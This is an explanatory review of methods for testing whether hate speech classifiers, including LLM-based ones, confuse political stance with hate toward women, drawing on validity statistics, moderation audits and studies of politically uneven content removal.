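Some researchers have instead varied the political group that a sentence names. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, combined the names of 125 groups, 17 of them ideological, with the same set of hostile phrases. They gave the resulting 958,500 sentences to seven systems, including GPT-4o, and recorded a hate score from 0 to 1 for each sentence.

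The average score for hostility toward "woke people" ranged from 0.42 on OpenAI's moderation service to 0.94 on Mistral's. Much of this difference comes from how strict the systems are in general rather than from politics. Mistral's service also averaged 0.94 over all groups, and Perspective scored 0.51 both for "woke people" and overall.

Across the seven systems, the same hostile phrases scored an average of 0.56 when aimed at ideological groups and 0.77 when aimed at gender groups. Some of the group names in the data are slurs, which may raise the scores of certain categories. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that these systems react more strongly to attacks on political groups than to attacks on women. Because all the sentences are hostile, they don't show how the systems treat a harmless political opinion.

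*Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) uses another design, which keeps the statement the same and changes only the party it is attributed to. Each model rated 200 political statements five times, four times with a party's name and once without. The design comes from an earlier experiment in which human coders rated statements more positively when they were attributed to Austria's Greens and more negatively when attributed to the far-right FPÖ. The same method would work for hate speech. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) similarly added signs of the speaker's ethnicity and counted how often an LLM's hate label flipped, which happened less often with larger models.

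### Crossing hate with politics

To test whether a classifier for hate toward women responds to opposition to the left, a team has to vary both in the same set of sentences. Each sentence has four versions, since it can be hateful toward women or not, and can oppose a left-wing policy or not. The example below and its flag rates are invented.

| Version | Sentence | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and politics | "Women are disgusting, and the wealth tax is a mistake." | 94% |
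| Hate only | "Women are disgusting, and the bus timetable is a mistake." | 41% |
| Politics only | "Women are on the panel, and the wealth tax is a mistake." | 37% |
| Neither | "Women are on the panel, and the bus timetable is a mistake." | 3% |

All four sentences mention women and complain about something, so neither feature can explain the differences in flag rate. Adding hate raises the rate by 57 points in political sentences (94 − 37) and by 38 points in nonpolitical ones (41 − 3), an average of 47.5. Adding politics raises it by 53 points in hateful sentences (94 − 41) and by 34 points in harmless ones (37 − 3), an average of 43.5.

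This classifier does detect hate toward women, but it gives nearly as much weight to politics. A test with only the first and last versions would not have revealed this, because the classifier would have flagged 94% of the first and 3% of the last and appeared to work very well.

The 34-point gap between the harmless versions matters most for political speech. With 200 sets of sentences, the gap's margin of error would be about seven points. Suppose the same rates held for the 10,000 posts the classifier screens in the earlier invented example, where harmless political posts greatly outnumber hateful ones. It would flag about 1,027 posts, of which 733 would be harmless political posts and 57 would be hateful.

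The wealth tax and the bus timetable differ in topic as well as in political stance. Another version could oppose a right-wing policy, such as "Women are on the panel, and the border wall is a mistake". If the classifier flagged this as often as the sentence about the wealth tax, it would be responding to political criticism in general. If it flagged only the sentence about the wealth tax, opposition to the left would be the more likely cause. The team would need to test many policies and phrasings to rule out an effect of particular words.

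No one appears to have published a test that crosses hate toward women with opposition to the left in matched sentences.

### Real text that comes close

Some collections of real text label stance and hate separately. *Hate Towards the Political Opponent* (2021) presents tweets about the 2020 US election, labeled for the writer's stance on the candidates and for hateful or offensive speech. Tweets against Biden contained more hate than tweets against Trump. A researcher could use these labels to compare how often a classifier flags harmless tweets from each side.

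*Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* covers hostility to women more directly. An LLM classifier labelled 6,531 speeches for their stance on women's political rights and, separately, for sexism. It found sexism in 54% of the speeches opposing those rights and 21% of those supporting them. Stance and sexism are therefore correlated, but neither determines the other. The classifier missed about half of the sexist speeches in a human-labelled sample, so the true rates are probably higher. That sample has only 30 opposing speeches, too few to test whether the classifier treats opposition itself as sexism.

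The closest evidence on policy criticism comes from *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, in which Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) tried to separate hostility toward immigrants from criticism of immigration policy in comments on German parties' TikTok accounts. They gave GPT-5.2 the same comments with two different prompts. One asked for a single judgement. The other asked whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed these groups negatively. The table shows how far the model's flag rate was above or below that of the human annotators, who had answered the same two questions.

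| Topic of the comments | Single judgement | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare and economic competition | +28.7 points | +0.7 points |
| Crime and public safety | +21.2 points | +4.5 points |
| Islam | +21.1 points | −2.6 points |
| Border control | +45.1 points | +49.0 points |

Hakimi and colleagues infer that when the model made a single judgement, words about immigration combined with a negative tone were enough to trigger a flag. Asking it two questions instead removed most of the excess flags on the first three topics, but not on border control. A second model, Qwen3.5, flagged comments on border control 55 to 63 points more often than people did.

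These results suggest that LLM classifiers can mistake a political position for hostility to a group, and that rewording the prompt sometimes helps. But the comments on border control differed from the others in more than their topic, and there were too few of them to affect the overall scores much. The annotators often disagreed about whether a comment was hostile. They were also told to count "deportation rhetoric" as hostility, so some demands for a stricter policy were hostile by definition.

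## Statistical tests against a correlated construct

Matched sentences show how a classifier scores text written for the test. To see how it scores real posts, a team needs posts that people have labeled for both hate toward women and the rival construct, such as opposition to the left. The team can then compare how strongly the classifier's scores correlate with each set of labels.

### Two constructs, each measured in two ways

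Campbell and Fiske designed the multitrait-multimethod matrix for such comparisons. It lists the correlations between measures of several constructs ("traits"), with each construct measured by several methods. The smallest version has two constructs and two methods. Suppose a hate classifier scores posts for hate toward women, a stance classifier scores them for opposition to the left, and human coders rate the same posts for both. These four measures have six pairwise correlations. The table gives invented figures for two hate classifiers, A and B, with the same stance classifier and coders.

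| Pair of measures | With hate classifier A | With hate classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Hate classifier and coders' hate ratings | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Stance classifier and coders' stance ratings | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Hate classifier and stance classifier | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Coders' hate ratings and stance ratings | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Hate classifier and coders' stance ratings | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Stance classifier and coders' hate ratings | 0.15 | 0.15 |

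The first two rows compare different measures of the same construct, so their correlations should be well above zero. Both hate classifiers meet this requirement for convergent validity. If a team reported only the first row, B would look mediocre but usable.

The other requirements concern discriminant validity. A hate classifier should correlate more with the coders' hate ratings than with their stance ratings. A does (0.70 against 0.18), but B does not (0.55 against 0.60), so B's scores follow the politics of a post slightly more closely than its hatefulness. It should also correlate more with the coders' hate ratings than with the stance classifier, and again only A does. Campbell and Fiske thought most psychological tests of their day would fail this last comparison.

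Their final requirement is that the constructs show the same pattern of correlations whichever methods are used. Two constructs have too few correlations to form a pattern, so a team would need a third, such as offensive language in general.

The matrix needs more than one method because measures made in the same way can correlate for that reason alone. Campbell and Fiske cite a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy and honesty. The two sets of ratings correlated 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) warns of the same effect when researchers apply similar tests for racial and gender bias to one language model. In the hate speech example, two classifiers built on the same language model might share errors, and coders who dislike a post's politics might rate it as more hateful.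 Having different people code hate and stance would reduce the second problem.

### Why no fixed correlation marks a failure

A simple cutoff, such as failing any classifier that correlates above 0.5 with political stance, could reject a perfect hate classifier. In the skewed training set of 1,000 posts described earlier, hate toward women and opposition to the left correlate at 0.79, so a perfect classifier's output would also correlate at 0.79 with political stance.

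Hate and politics have a correlation of only 0.02 in the 10,000 posts in use. On these posts, the classifier from the crossed sentence test, which flagged 37% of harmless political sentences and 3% of other harmless ones, would have a correlation of 0.46 with political stance. If the cutoff is lenient enough for the perfect classifier to pass on the first set, this faulty classifier would also pass on the posts in use.

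Measurement error also affects the correlation. Rönkkö and Cho define discriminant validity using the correlation that remains after correcting for error, because noisy measures correlate less than the things they measure. The usual correction is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

where reliability runs from 0 to 1 and describes how consistent a measure is. An observed correlation of 0.50 becomes 0.56 if both reliabilities are 0.9, but 0.91 if they are 0.6 and 0.5. In the second case, two measures that looked moderately related are nearly interchangeable.

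Rönkkö and Cho set no limit on the correlation, even after the correction, and require only that it be "low enough" for the measures to count as measuring distinct constructs. This makes discriminant validity a matter of degree, though none of the organisational studies they reviewed treated it that way.

High reliability doesn't establish validity. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) found that language models' annotations of people's concerns about AI risk were reproducible but diverged systematically from survey answers. An LLM classifier could similarly label the same posts as hateful every time because of the political views they express.

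A partial correlation is more useful than a cutoff here. It estimates how closely the classifier's scores follow political stance among posts that the coders found equally hateful. If s is the classifier's score, p the coders' stance rating and h their hate rating, then

partial correlation = (r_sp − r_sh × r_hp) / √((1 − r_sh²)(1 − r_hp²))

Controlling for the coders' hate ratings lowers classifier A's correlation with political stance from 0.18 to 0.06. Classifier B's correlation stays at 0.60, so the real association between hate and politics explains almost none of it. If the ratings are noisy, however, some correlation may remain even for a valid classifier.

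### A measure of political hostility checked against a survey

Political scientists carried out a related check on real tweets in a 2023 study in the *British Journal of Political Science*. They recruited American Twitter users through the polling company YouGov and asked them about their political interest, political knowledge and own hostility online. With the users' consent, they also collected about 5.1 million tweets the users had posted between March 2019 and March 2020.

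The researchers wanted to measure online political hostility without labelling any tweets by hand. They used word vectors, lists of numbers that place words close together if people use them in similar contexts. For each tweet, they averaged the vectors of its words and calculated how close the average was to the vector for "political", the vector for "hate", and the sum of the two, which they called "political hate". The method depends on what Twitter users associate with these words, and the researchers did not present it as a measure of hate speech.

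The researchers expected the political hate score to correlate with political interest and knowledge, because interested people tweet more about politics. They expected weaker correlations for two general measures of hostility: toxicity scores from Google's Perspective and a dictionary that rates words as positive or negative.

The results matched these expectations. The "political" score correlated 0.45 with political interest and 0.48 with political knowledge, and the "hate" score correlated 0.30 with self-reported hostility. Political hate correlated with interest and knowledge about twice as strongly as toxicity and the dictionary scores did. The researchers concluded that their measure had strong divergent validity.

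That conclusion is too broad. The comparison shows that toxicity scores miss the political part of political hate, which is unsurprising because they measure rude or unreasonable language. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) points out that researchers can't assume toxicity scores capture hate speech either. But the comparison doesn't show that the new measure excludes harmless political speech. People who often discuss politics calmly probably also have high political interest and knowledge, so a measure that detected only politics would correlate with both. Partial correlations suit this question better, and the researchers also calculated some to separate the political part of their measure from the hateful part.

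The survey correlations also describe people rather than posts, so they can't show whether the measure distinguishes a hateful tweet from a political one by the same person. To get evidence about individual tweets, the researchers had four experts rate 2,500 of them for hostility and, separately, for whether they were political. They combined the two ratings into an expert measure of political hate, then split both this measure and their own at the average. The two measures agreed on 74% of tweets, compared with 50% expected by chance. This agreement is convergent evidence, but the separate ratings could also serve as the human-rated measures in a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

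The study probably also shows the effect of a shared method. Three text-based measures of political hate correlated about 0.8 with one another, far above the 0.30 between the "hate" score and self-reported hostility. The 0.8 may be partly due to all three measures using the same tweets.

### Coston's test

In January 2026, Coston proposed a significance test for discriminant validity. It requires a permissible outcome, which the classifier is meant to predict, and an impermissible one. Here, the permissible outcome is the coders' label for hate toward women, and the impermissible one is their label for opposition to the left. The test has four steps:

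1. The team sets aside some labelled posts for calibration, which turns each score into a probability. It does this separately for each outcome, using the formula P = 1 / (1 + exp(A × score + B)) and fitting A and B to that outcome's labels. A post then has one probability of being hateful and another of opposing the left.
2. On the remaining posts, the team calculates a loss for each outcome, such as the squared difference between the probability and the label. If a post has an 80% probability of being hateful, the loss is 0.04 if it is hateful and 0.64 if it is not.
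3. For each post, the team subtracts the hate loss from the stance loss. A positive difference means that the classifier predicted hate better than stance.
4. A one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test checks whether the differences tend to be positive. It ranks them by size, ignoring their signs, then adds the ranks of the positive differences and subtracts those of the negative ones.

For example, suppose five posts have differences of +0.30, +0.20, +0.15, +0.10 and −0.05. Ranking them by size and keeping their signs gives a sum of 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 − 1 = 13. If each difference were equally likely to be positive or negative, 2 of the 32 possible combinations of signs would give a sum of at least 13, so the p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. The classifier doesn't pass at the usual 5% level, even though it predicted hate better on four of the five posts.

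Coston treats a failure to pass as inconclusive. The test starts by assuming that the classifier predicts the impermissible outcome at least as well as the permissible one. It limits the chance of passing such a classifier to 5%, but it doesn't limit the chance of failing to pass one that predicts the permissible outcome better. This can easily happen when the sample is small, so Coston recommends collecting more data before rethinking the prediction task.

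### Testing the rule "flag opposition to left-wing ideology"

The invented set of 1,000 posts shows what the test adds to F1. The political rule flags 420 posts, of which 360 are hateful, and leaves 580, of which 40 are hateful. Calibration for hate therefore gives flagged posts a probability of 360/420, or 0.857, and the others 40/580, or 0.069. The average squared-error loss for hate is

(420 × 0.857 × 0.143 + 580 × 0.069 × 0.931) / 1,000 = 0.089

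The rule predicts opposition to the left perfectly, so its loss for political stance is 0. Every difference is negative, so the rule cannot pass the test no matter how many posts the team collects.

The table compares the rule with two other invented classifiers from earlier sections, applied to the same 1,000 posts.

| Classifier | Loss for hate | Loss for political stance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
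| Flags every political post | 0.089 | 0 | Does not pass |
| Flags 90% of hateful and 10% of harmless posts, whatever their politics | 0.089 | 0.147 | Passes |
| Flags 37% of harmless political posts and 3% of other harmless ones | 0.076 | 0.083 | Passes |

Coston's test separates the first two classifiers, which have the same F1 on these posts, because it also uses labels for political stance.

The third classifier, from the crossed sentence test, predicts hate only slightly better than politics, but with 1,000 posts the difference is enough to pass the statistical test. Passing therefore rules out only the extreme case where a classifier predicts politics at least as well as hate. A team would still need to compare the flag rates for harmless political posts and harmless nonpolitical posts.

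### Several outcomes and several models

Coston's second test can be used when a team has more than one permissible outcome, meaning an acceptable measure of the intended construct, such as labels from crowdworkers, from experts and from women who receive abuse. For each post, the test ranks the classifier's losses on all the outcomes, with rank 1 for the best-predicted outcome. With three permissible outcomes and one impermissible one, the impermissible outcome would have an average rank of 2.5 if the classifier predicted all four equally well. A valid classifier should predict it worse, which would raise its average rank. To get a p-value, the team shuffles the four losses within each post many times and counts how often the impermissible outcome's average rank is at least as high as the observed one.

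Testing several models or several rival constructs increases the chance that at least one test passes by luck. Coston therefore uses Holm's correction, which orders the p-values from smallest to largest. With four tests, the smallest must be at most 0.05/4 (0.0125), the next 0.05/3 (0.0167), and the last two 0.025 and 0.05. Once a p-value exceeds its limit, that test and all later ones fail.

The correction made a difference when Coston tested COMPAS, a score that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. The permissible outcome was re-arrest within two years, and the impermissible outcomes were being under 25 and being Black. The p-value for race was 0.0255. COMPAS would have passed if race had been the only test, but with two tests the limit was 0.025. The p-value for age was close to 1, so COMPAS passed neither test.

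### A law school model that looked acceptable

In Coston's main example, a model uses applicants' admission test scores and college grades to predict whether their first-year law school grades will be above the median. The permissible outcomes are first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam, and the impermissible ones are gender and race. An ordinary logistic regression passed the test for gender but not for race. Its scores correlated 0.39 with race and only 0.22 to 0.29 with the permissible outcomes.

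Coston also trained a model against an adversary, a second network trained to predict an applicant's race from the model's internal representation. Training penalises the model when the adversary succeeds. The correlation with race fell to 0.10, below the correlations of 0.14 to 0.21 with the permissible outcomes, so a researcher who looked only at correlations might have accepted the model. But it failed Coston's test, with a p-value close to 1. Without calibration, it would have passed. Coston concludes that a model's raw scores can be far from the race labels and still contain information about race, which calibration recovers.

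However, the result may be due more to how many applicants were white. About 93% were, so a program that ignored the applications and gave everyone a 93% probability of being white would have a squared-error loss of 0.065 (0.93 × 0.07). If it gave everyone a 50% probability of above-median grades, its loss for grades would be 0.25. Separate calibration doesn't remove this difference, because it adjusts the probabilities to match how common each outcome is.

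Coston's additional test on family income appears to show the same effect. The logistic regression could barely distinguish applicants in the highest income category from the rest, with an AUC of 0.54. Yet for 92% of applicants, its loss was lower for income than for grades, and about the same share of applicants were outside the highest income category.

The failure to pass is therefore weak evidence that the adversarially trained model still tracked race more closely than academic success. The model retained some information about race, with an AUC of 0.64, but its AUCs for final grades (0.62) and passing the bar (0.65) were similar. The example still shows that a low correlation with the impermissible outcome is not enough to pass the test.

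For hate speech, the imbalance could have the opposite effect and let a useless classifier pass. Among the invented posts the classifier sees in use, 1% are hateful and 20% are political. After calibration, random scores would have a loss of about 0.010 for hate and 0.161 for political stance, so they would pass the test. The training set avoids this problem because hate and politics are about equally common there (40% and 42%). A team using the test on real posts should choose a sample with similar shares, or compare each loss with the loss from always predicting that outcome's average rate.

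Coston applied the test only to law school admissions and COMPAS, and no one appears to have published a version for a hate speech classifier. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) used a simpler check on a different rival construct, running existing classifiers on texts labelled for mental health stigma. Hate speech predictions had no significant association with stigma, and toxicity scores identified it only weakly (AUC 0.60). The lack of association suggests that the hate speech predictions were not a proxy for stigma. But random predictions would also have no association with it, so the result needs to be combined with evidence that the classifier detects hate.

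### How seldom researchers report this evidence

In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025 that introduced ways to measure social constructs in text. They coded the evidence in each paper as "yes" if it met rigorous standards, "partial" if it was indirect or informal, and "no" if it was missing.

| Type of evidence | Yes | Partial | No |
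|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Convergent validity | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| Discriminant validity | 0 | 11 | 6 |
| Prediction of outside outcomes | 1 | 3 | 13 |

None of the papers fully demonstrated discriminant validity. Li and colleagues coded two of them, both of which introduced hate speech datasets in 2021, as partial. Vidgen and colleagues included difficult harmless examples so that keywords alone would be less useful, but reported no formal test of discriminant validity. ElSherief and colleagues separated implicit from explicit hate, but gave limited evidence that their measure differed from offensiveness or negativity. Li and colleagues coded the study by Feng and colleagues on politically slanted pretraining as "no" because it did not test whether its measure of political leaning responded to keywords or the wording of the prompt.

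The standard for a "yes" was strict. One paper on social solidarity reported a low correlation with sentiment but counted only as partial because it had not systematically tested other rival constructs. Li and colleagues chose well-known papers rather than a random sample, and recommend that future work use independent coders and report their agreement. The counts are therefore a rough guide to what researchers report.

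Li and colleagues also demonstrate a two-step check on a classifier that scores Reddit comments for gratitude. First, they tried to predict its scores from features unrelated to gratitude. Length and style explained 2% of the variation, but topic explained 78%. Then they tested whether adding the scores to these features improved predictions of the human labels, and the AUC rose from 0.966 to 0.983.

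They treat a high figure in the first step as a warning sign, but it is hard to interpret here because they derived the topic features from the words in the comments, and people usually express gratitude with words such as "thanks". Much of the 78% may therefore reflect gratitude itself. Slurs would cause the same problem in a test of hate toward women. Separate human labels for political stance would avoid it, because coders can mark a post as opposing the left without relying on the words that make it hateful.

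## What classifiers flag in real posts, and the cost to political speech

Researchers seldom have human labels for both hate and political stance on real posts. They can still learn what a detector responds to by sorting the posts it flagged by target. Ferrara (2026) did this in *Manufactured Divisiveness* for seven government-linked online influence campaigns, using an archive of 25 million tweets from 8,275 accounts.

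Ferrara gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, 40,464 pairs, each consisting of a tweet and a possible target. The model judged each pair under a permissive prompt and a strict one, and a pair counted as positive only if the model flagged it both times. The 5,457 positives were then sorted by a written rule. Attacks on people based on religion, ethnicity, nationality, immigration, gender or sexuality counted as identity hate. Attacks on parties, ideologies or politicians counted as partisan, and attacks on governments or their foreign policy counted as invective against states. For ambiguous targets, such as nationalities and immigrants, the category also depended on the narrative the tweet promoted.

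| Campaign | Identity hate | Partisan attacks | Invective against states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, on Muslims and US divisions | 68.0% | 22.2% | 9.8% |
| Russia, Internet Research Agency | 60.9% | 32.9% | 6.3% |
| Iran, first campaign | 32.0% | 4.2% | 63.8% |
| Iran, second campaign | 29.5% | 19.6% | 50.9% |
| Venezuela, in Spanish | 3.9% | 94.2% | 1.9% |
| Venezuela, in English | 22.5% | 75.3% | 2.2% |
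| Bengali-language campaign | 48.4% | 48.4% | 3.2% |
| All seven | 50.1% | 30.4% | 19.5% |

A researcher who reported these flags as hate would be almost entirely wrong about the Spanish-language Venezuelan campaign and would report about twice the real amount of hate across all seven campaigns. Ferrara also tried narrower and broader definitions of identity hate. Between 45.1% and 66.9% of the flagged posts met these definitions, so the overstatement ranges from 1.5 to 2.2 times. Only 18.7% of the flagged posts both attacked people's identity and either dehumanised them or called for their exclusion or harm.

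The problem occurred on both political sides. In a separate collection of English tweets from the Internet Research Agency, other researchers had already labeled accounts as posing as right-wing or left-wing Americans. Partisan attacks made up 57.4% of the flagged tweets from the right-wing accounts and 58.7% of those from the left-wing accounts.

Ferrara's prompts asked the model to find hostile or divisive posts about any out-group, including political opponents, which partly explains the result. The model was right to flag partisan attacks, but calling those posts hate is a mistake, one that Ferrara argues is routine in studies of such campaigns. If the prompt had asked only for hate toward women, the model might have flagged far fewer partisan attacks. Nearly all the positives are hostile posts, so they can't show how the model treats a harmless political opinion.

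Ferrara measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. On 100 randomly chosen tweets, the detector and a human labeller had a kappa of 0.82. The sorting rule is less reliable, with a kappa of 0.52 against an expert on 110 of the positives. It chose the same category as the expert for 68% of them.

Agreement was also low on 102 tweets that Ferrara selected because they were hard to judge. Three experts judged only whether each tweet was hostile or divisive, and their kappas with one another ranged from 0.37 to 0.50. The detector's kappa with their majority was 0.44, lower than 0.82 because the tweets were harder. Ferrara gave the same tweets to 19 language models, and each expert agreed most with a different model. A team that validates a classifier against one person's labels could therefore choose a model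 that another expert would reject.

These campaigns were propaganda operations, so their mix of targets may differ from that of ordinary users. The rule also puts gender in the same category as religion and ethnicity, so the 50.1% doesn't show how much of the hate targeted women.

### Whether partisan hostility is hate

Ferrara's count depends on not treating partisan attacks as hate. Some political communication researchers similarly distinguish incivility from intolerance toward groups. One reason is that parties compete for power, and voters need to be free to attack them harshly. Another is that people can leave a party, but they can also leave a religion, which definitions of hate speech commonly protect.

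Research that Ferrara cites suggests two objections. Many people treat their party as part of who they are, so hostility to its supporters can resemble hostility to a religious or ethnic group. Partisan attacks can also carry coded hate. A post against "globalists" may be about trade policy or may be a coded attack on Jews. Ferrara therefore calls 50.1% a lower bound on identity hate, although the narrowest definition in the same study gives 45.1%.

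The 2025 hate policies of Meta, YouTube and X protected people on the basis of characteristics such as race, religion, sex and disability, and none listed political affiliation. Under those policies, an insult to socialists was not hate speech, though a threat against them could break separate rules on violence or harassment. A classifier that flags both as hate may lead a platform to remove the threat correctly but under the wrong rule, and to remove an insult that its rules allow.

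### Errors in commercial moderation services

Many websites use a ready-made classifier. Google's Perspective alone processed 500 million requests a day in 2021. *Lost in Moderation* audited five such services in 2024 with more than five million queries. The table shows its results for 50,000 comments from news sites (the Civil Comments dataset) and 14,000 short social media posts (HateXplain).

| Service | News comments: harmless flagged | News comments: harmful missed | Short posts: harmless flagged | Short posts: harmful missed |
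|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 44.2% | 20.0% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 76.8% | 4.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 41.1% | 8.9% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 61.2% | 10.3% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 42.3% | 20.6% |

Half the posts in each dataset were harmful, which is far more than on a real platform. If 1% of 10,000 comments were harmful, even a false positive rate of 3.3% would mean that Perspective wrongly flagged about 327 comments and correctly flagged 79.

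To find the causes, two of the auditors read a random sample of 928 false positives from HateXplain and from ToxiGen, the dataset of statements written by GPT-3. Depending on the service, 6% to 27% of the errors were neutral statements that mentioned a group, and 9% to 35% were descriptive statements. Counter-speech (replies that challenge hate) made up 6% to 9%, and 2% to 9% involved targets that hate speech definitions don't protect. The auditors judged 2% to 13% of the supposed errors to be hateful after all, so some of the errors were in the datasets' labels.

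These figures suggest that the services responded strongly to the names of groups. A classifier could learn this from a dataset like HateXplain, in which 85% of the sentences containing one of the auditors' neutral terms for a marginalised group were labelled "hate speech". The services' own training data may differ.

The audit provides little evidence about political speech. "Tax" was among the five terms that contributed most to the Google service's false positives on HateXplain, and "traitor" was among the top five for OpenAI's. But the Google service flagged 77% of the harmless posts in that dataset, so its errors were not specific to posts about taxes. None of the eight groups that the auditors compared was political, and the providers may have changed their services since 2024.

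### Criticism of sexism labelled as sexist

Counter-speech is a particular problem for detecting hate toward women, because people who condemn sexism often use the same words as people who express it. Dutta and Banducci (2025), in *Online Anti-sexist Speech*, collected 1,343 tweets about female members of the British Parliament from days around political controversies in 2022. Annotators labelled 112 sexist, 108 anti-sexist and 1,123 neither. Five small open models then sorted the tweets into the same categories using four prompts.

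The best combination of model and prompt had an average F1 of 54 across the three categories. The highest accuracy was 84%, which a program could match by answering "neither" every time.

Dutta and Banducci report that the models frequently labelled anti-sexist tweets as sexist. In one of these tweets, the writer accused Tories of resorting to misogynist slurs because they were terrified of an MP. The main results combine all three categories, so they don't show how often this error occurred.

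In September and October 2022, when Liz Truss became prime minister and Rishi Sunak then replaced her, about 20% of the models' labels were "sexist". The annotators gave that label to 50 of the 755 tweets from those months, or 7%. As a rough estimate, even if the models had found all 50, two-thirds of all their sexist labels would have been wrong.

One tweet that a model wrongly labelled sexist accused Conservatives of contradicting themselves about North Sea oil. This closely resembles the error Yu and colleagues warned about, in which a classifier for hate toward women flags a political opinion, except that this writer was criticising the right. The study can't show that politics caused the errors, though, because nearly all the tweets concerned politicians and there was no nonpolitical group for comparison. A hostile tone or the mention of a woman may have caused them instead.

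The human labels are also unusual. For 510 of the tweets, three annotators voted and the researchers kept the label with the fewest votes, because they wanted to preserve minority views. If two annotators chose "neither" and one chose "sexist", for example, the tweet counted as sexist. A single person labelled each of the other 833 tweets. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore match how most readers would label the tweets.

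### What happens after a flag

The harm from a false positive depends on what a website does with the flag. *Lost in Moderation* describes several ways websites use flags. A small site may delete every comment that scores above a threshold. Another may act automatically on clear cases and send only posts near the threshold to human moderators, or it may show moderators the score and let them make every decision. Websites can also hold a post temporarily, add a warning, restrict it by age or country, or stop recommending it.

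When a platform automatically deletes flagged posts, every false positive is removed. Human review can correct these errors, unless moderators defer to the classifier's score or make the same mistake. Even a restored post may have missed most of its audience during the review. Demotion is especially hard for outsiders to study because the post stays online and only its reach changes.

### Whether removals fall unequally on political views

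If platforms relied on classifiers that mistake opposition to the left for hate, they would remove more harmless posts by conservatives than by others. Many conservatives believe that platforms treat them unfairly. *SoK* (2022) reviews research in which conservative users attributed the removal of their posts to liberal control of the platforms, while Black and transgender users attributed theirs to expressing their identities. The actual reasons for the removals may be different.

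Unequal removal rates wouldn't prove bias either, because one side may break the rules more often. In *Bias Misperceived*, Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2019) tried to separate the two explanations using 84,068 comments on 258 YouTube videos from political channels. They compared copies of the comment sections from January and June 2018 and found that about 3.2% of the comments had disappeared, more often under right-leaning videos than under left-leaning ones.

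But comments under right-leaning videos also contained more swear words, a category that included slurs. The videos had more dislikes too, which could mean that more viewers reported comments. The researchers combined these and other factors into a propensity score, which estimates how likely a comment with given features is to come from one political side. Among comments with similar scores, they found no significant difference between left and right. Comments on channels at either political extreme were about 50% more likely to disappear than those on channels near the centre.

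In *Reasoning about Political Bias in Content Moderation* (2020), the same researchers call this comparison a test of "separation". This criterion allows removal rates to differ between left and right only as far as legitimate grounds for removal explain the difference. The earlier comparison between harmless political posts and other harmless posts applies the same idea.

The study is good evidence against a simple claim of anti-conservative bias, but it can't rule out that the classifier measures the wrong construct. The researchers used a list of words instead of human labels to identify hate. They also chose which kinds of words to control for by checking which were associated with removal. These included swear words, words about public officials, such as "mayor", and words common in political argument, such as "propaganda" and "bias". If YouTube's system had penalised political vocabulary,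 and commenters on right-leaning videos had used more of it, controlling for these words would have hidden the effect.

Jiang and colleagues also couldn't tell whether YouTube's software, its moderators, the video's owner or the commenter had removed a comment. They recorded the political leaning of each video rather than each commenter, and a comment under a right-leaning video may come from a left-wing critic.

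*Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) compared removals of US news pages' Facebook posts before and after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Before the attack, removals were fairly balanced between left and right when weighted by engagement. Around the attack, they probably fell more heavily on right-leaning pages. Such a shift could come from what those pages posted, from stricter enforcement or from both.

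For misinformation, researchers have more evidence about whether users actually broke the rules. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, analysed 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 US election. Twitter was substantially more likely to suspend conservative users, but those users also shared more misinformation, so a neutral policy could have produced the gap in suspensions.

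Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, addressed the objection that fact-checkers may be biased. They used Community Notes, a system on X in which a post counts as misleading only if a diverse range of users agree. Community Notes flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. But sharing more misinformation doesn't imply posting more hate, so these results can't explain differences in how platforms enforce their hate policies.

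There is more direct evidence of political bias among human moderators. In a study of over a hundred Reddit communities, Justin Huang and colleagues found that volunteer moderators were more likely to remove comments whose politics opposed their own (University of Michigan, *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media feeds echo chambers*). A classifier trained on such decisions could learn the same bias.

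No published study appears to compare the posts a deployed hate classifier removes with independent human labels for both hate and political stance. Such a comparison is difficult for outsiders because they usually can't access removed posts. In 2020, Jiang and colleagues recommended that platforms preserve these posts. The errors on harmless posts show that classifiers could suppress political views, but no study has shown that they do so on a large scale.

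### Missed hate and inflated statistics

Missed hate is much better documented. On ToxiGen, where the hate is mostly implicit, the five commercial services missed between 33% and 75% of the harmful statements. The auditors read a sample of missed posts from ToxiGen and HateXplain and classed 19% to 28% as implicit hate. Another 8% to 15% referred to the target indirectly. Words such as "lucky" and "health" often led the services to treat a hateful statement as harmless. These results are consistent with classifiers that depend on group names and openly hostile words. It is unknown how much hate toward women goes undetected because a classifier responds to politics instead.

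A faulty classifier can also distort statistics about hate, even if nobody removes any posts. Ferrara's overstatement of about two times is a measured example, though that detector covered more than hate from the start. A faulty classifier can also distort comparisons between topics. In *Clicks, comments, consequences* (2025), a classifier labelled 0.83% of YouTube comments as hate speech, with significantly more on political topics. Political discussion may well attract more hate, but a classifier that treated political words as a sign of hate would produce the same pattern even if hate were equally common across topics.

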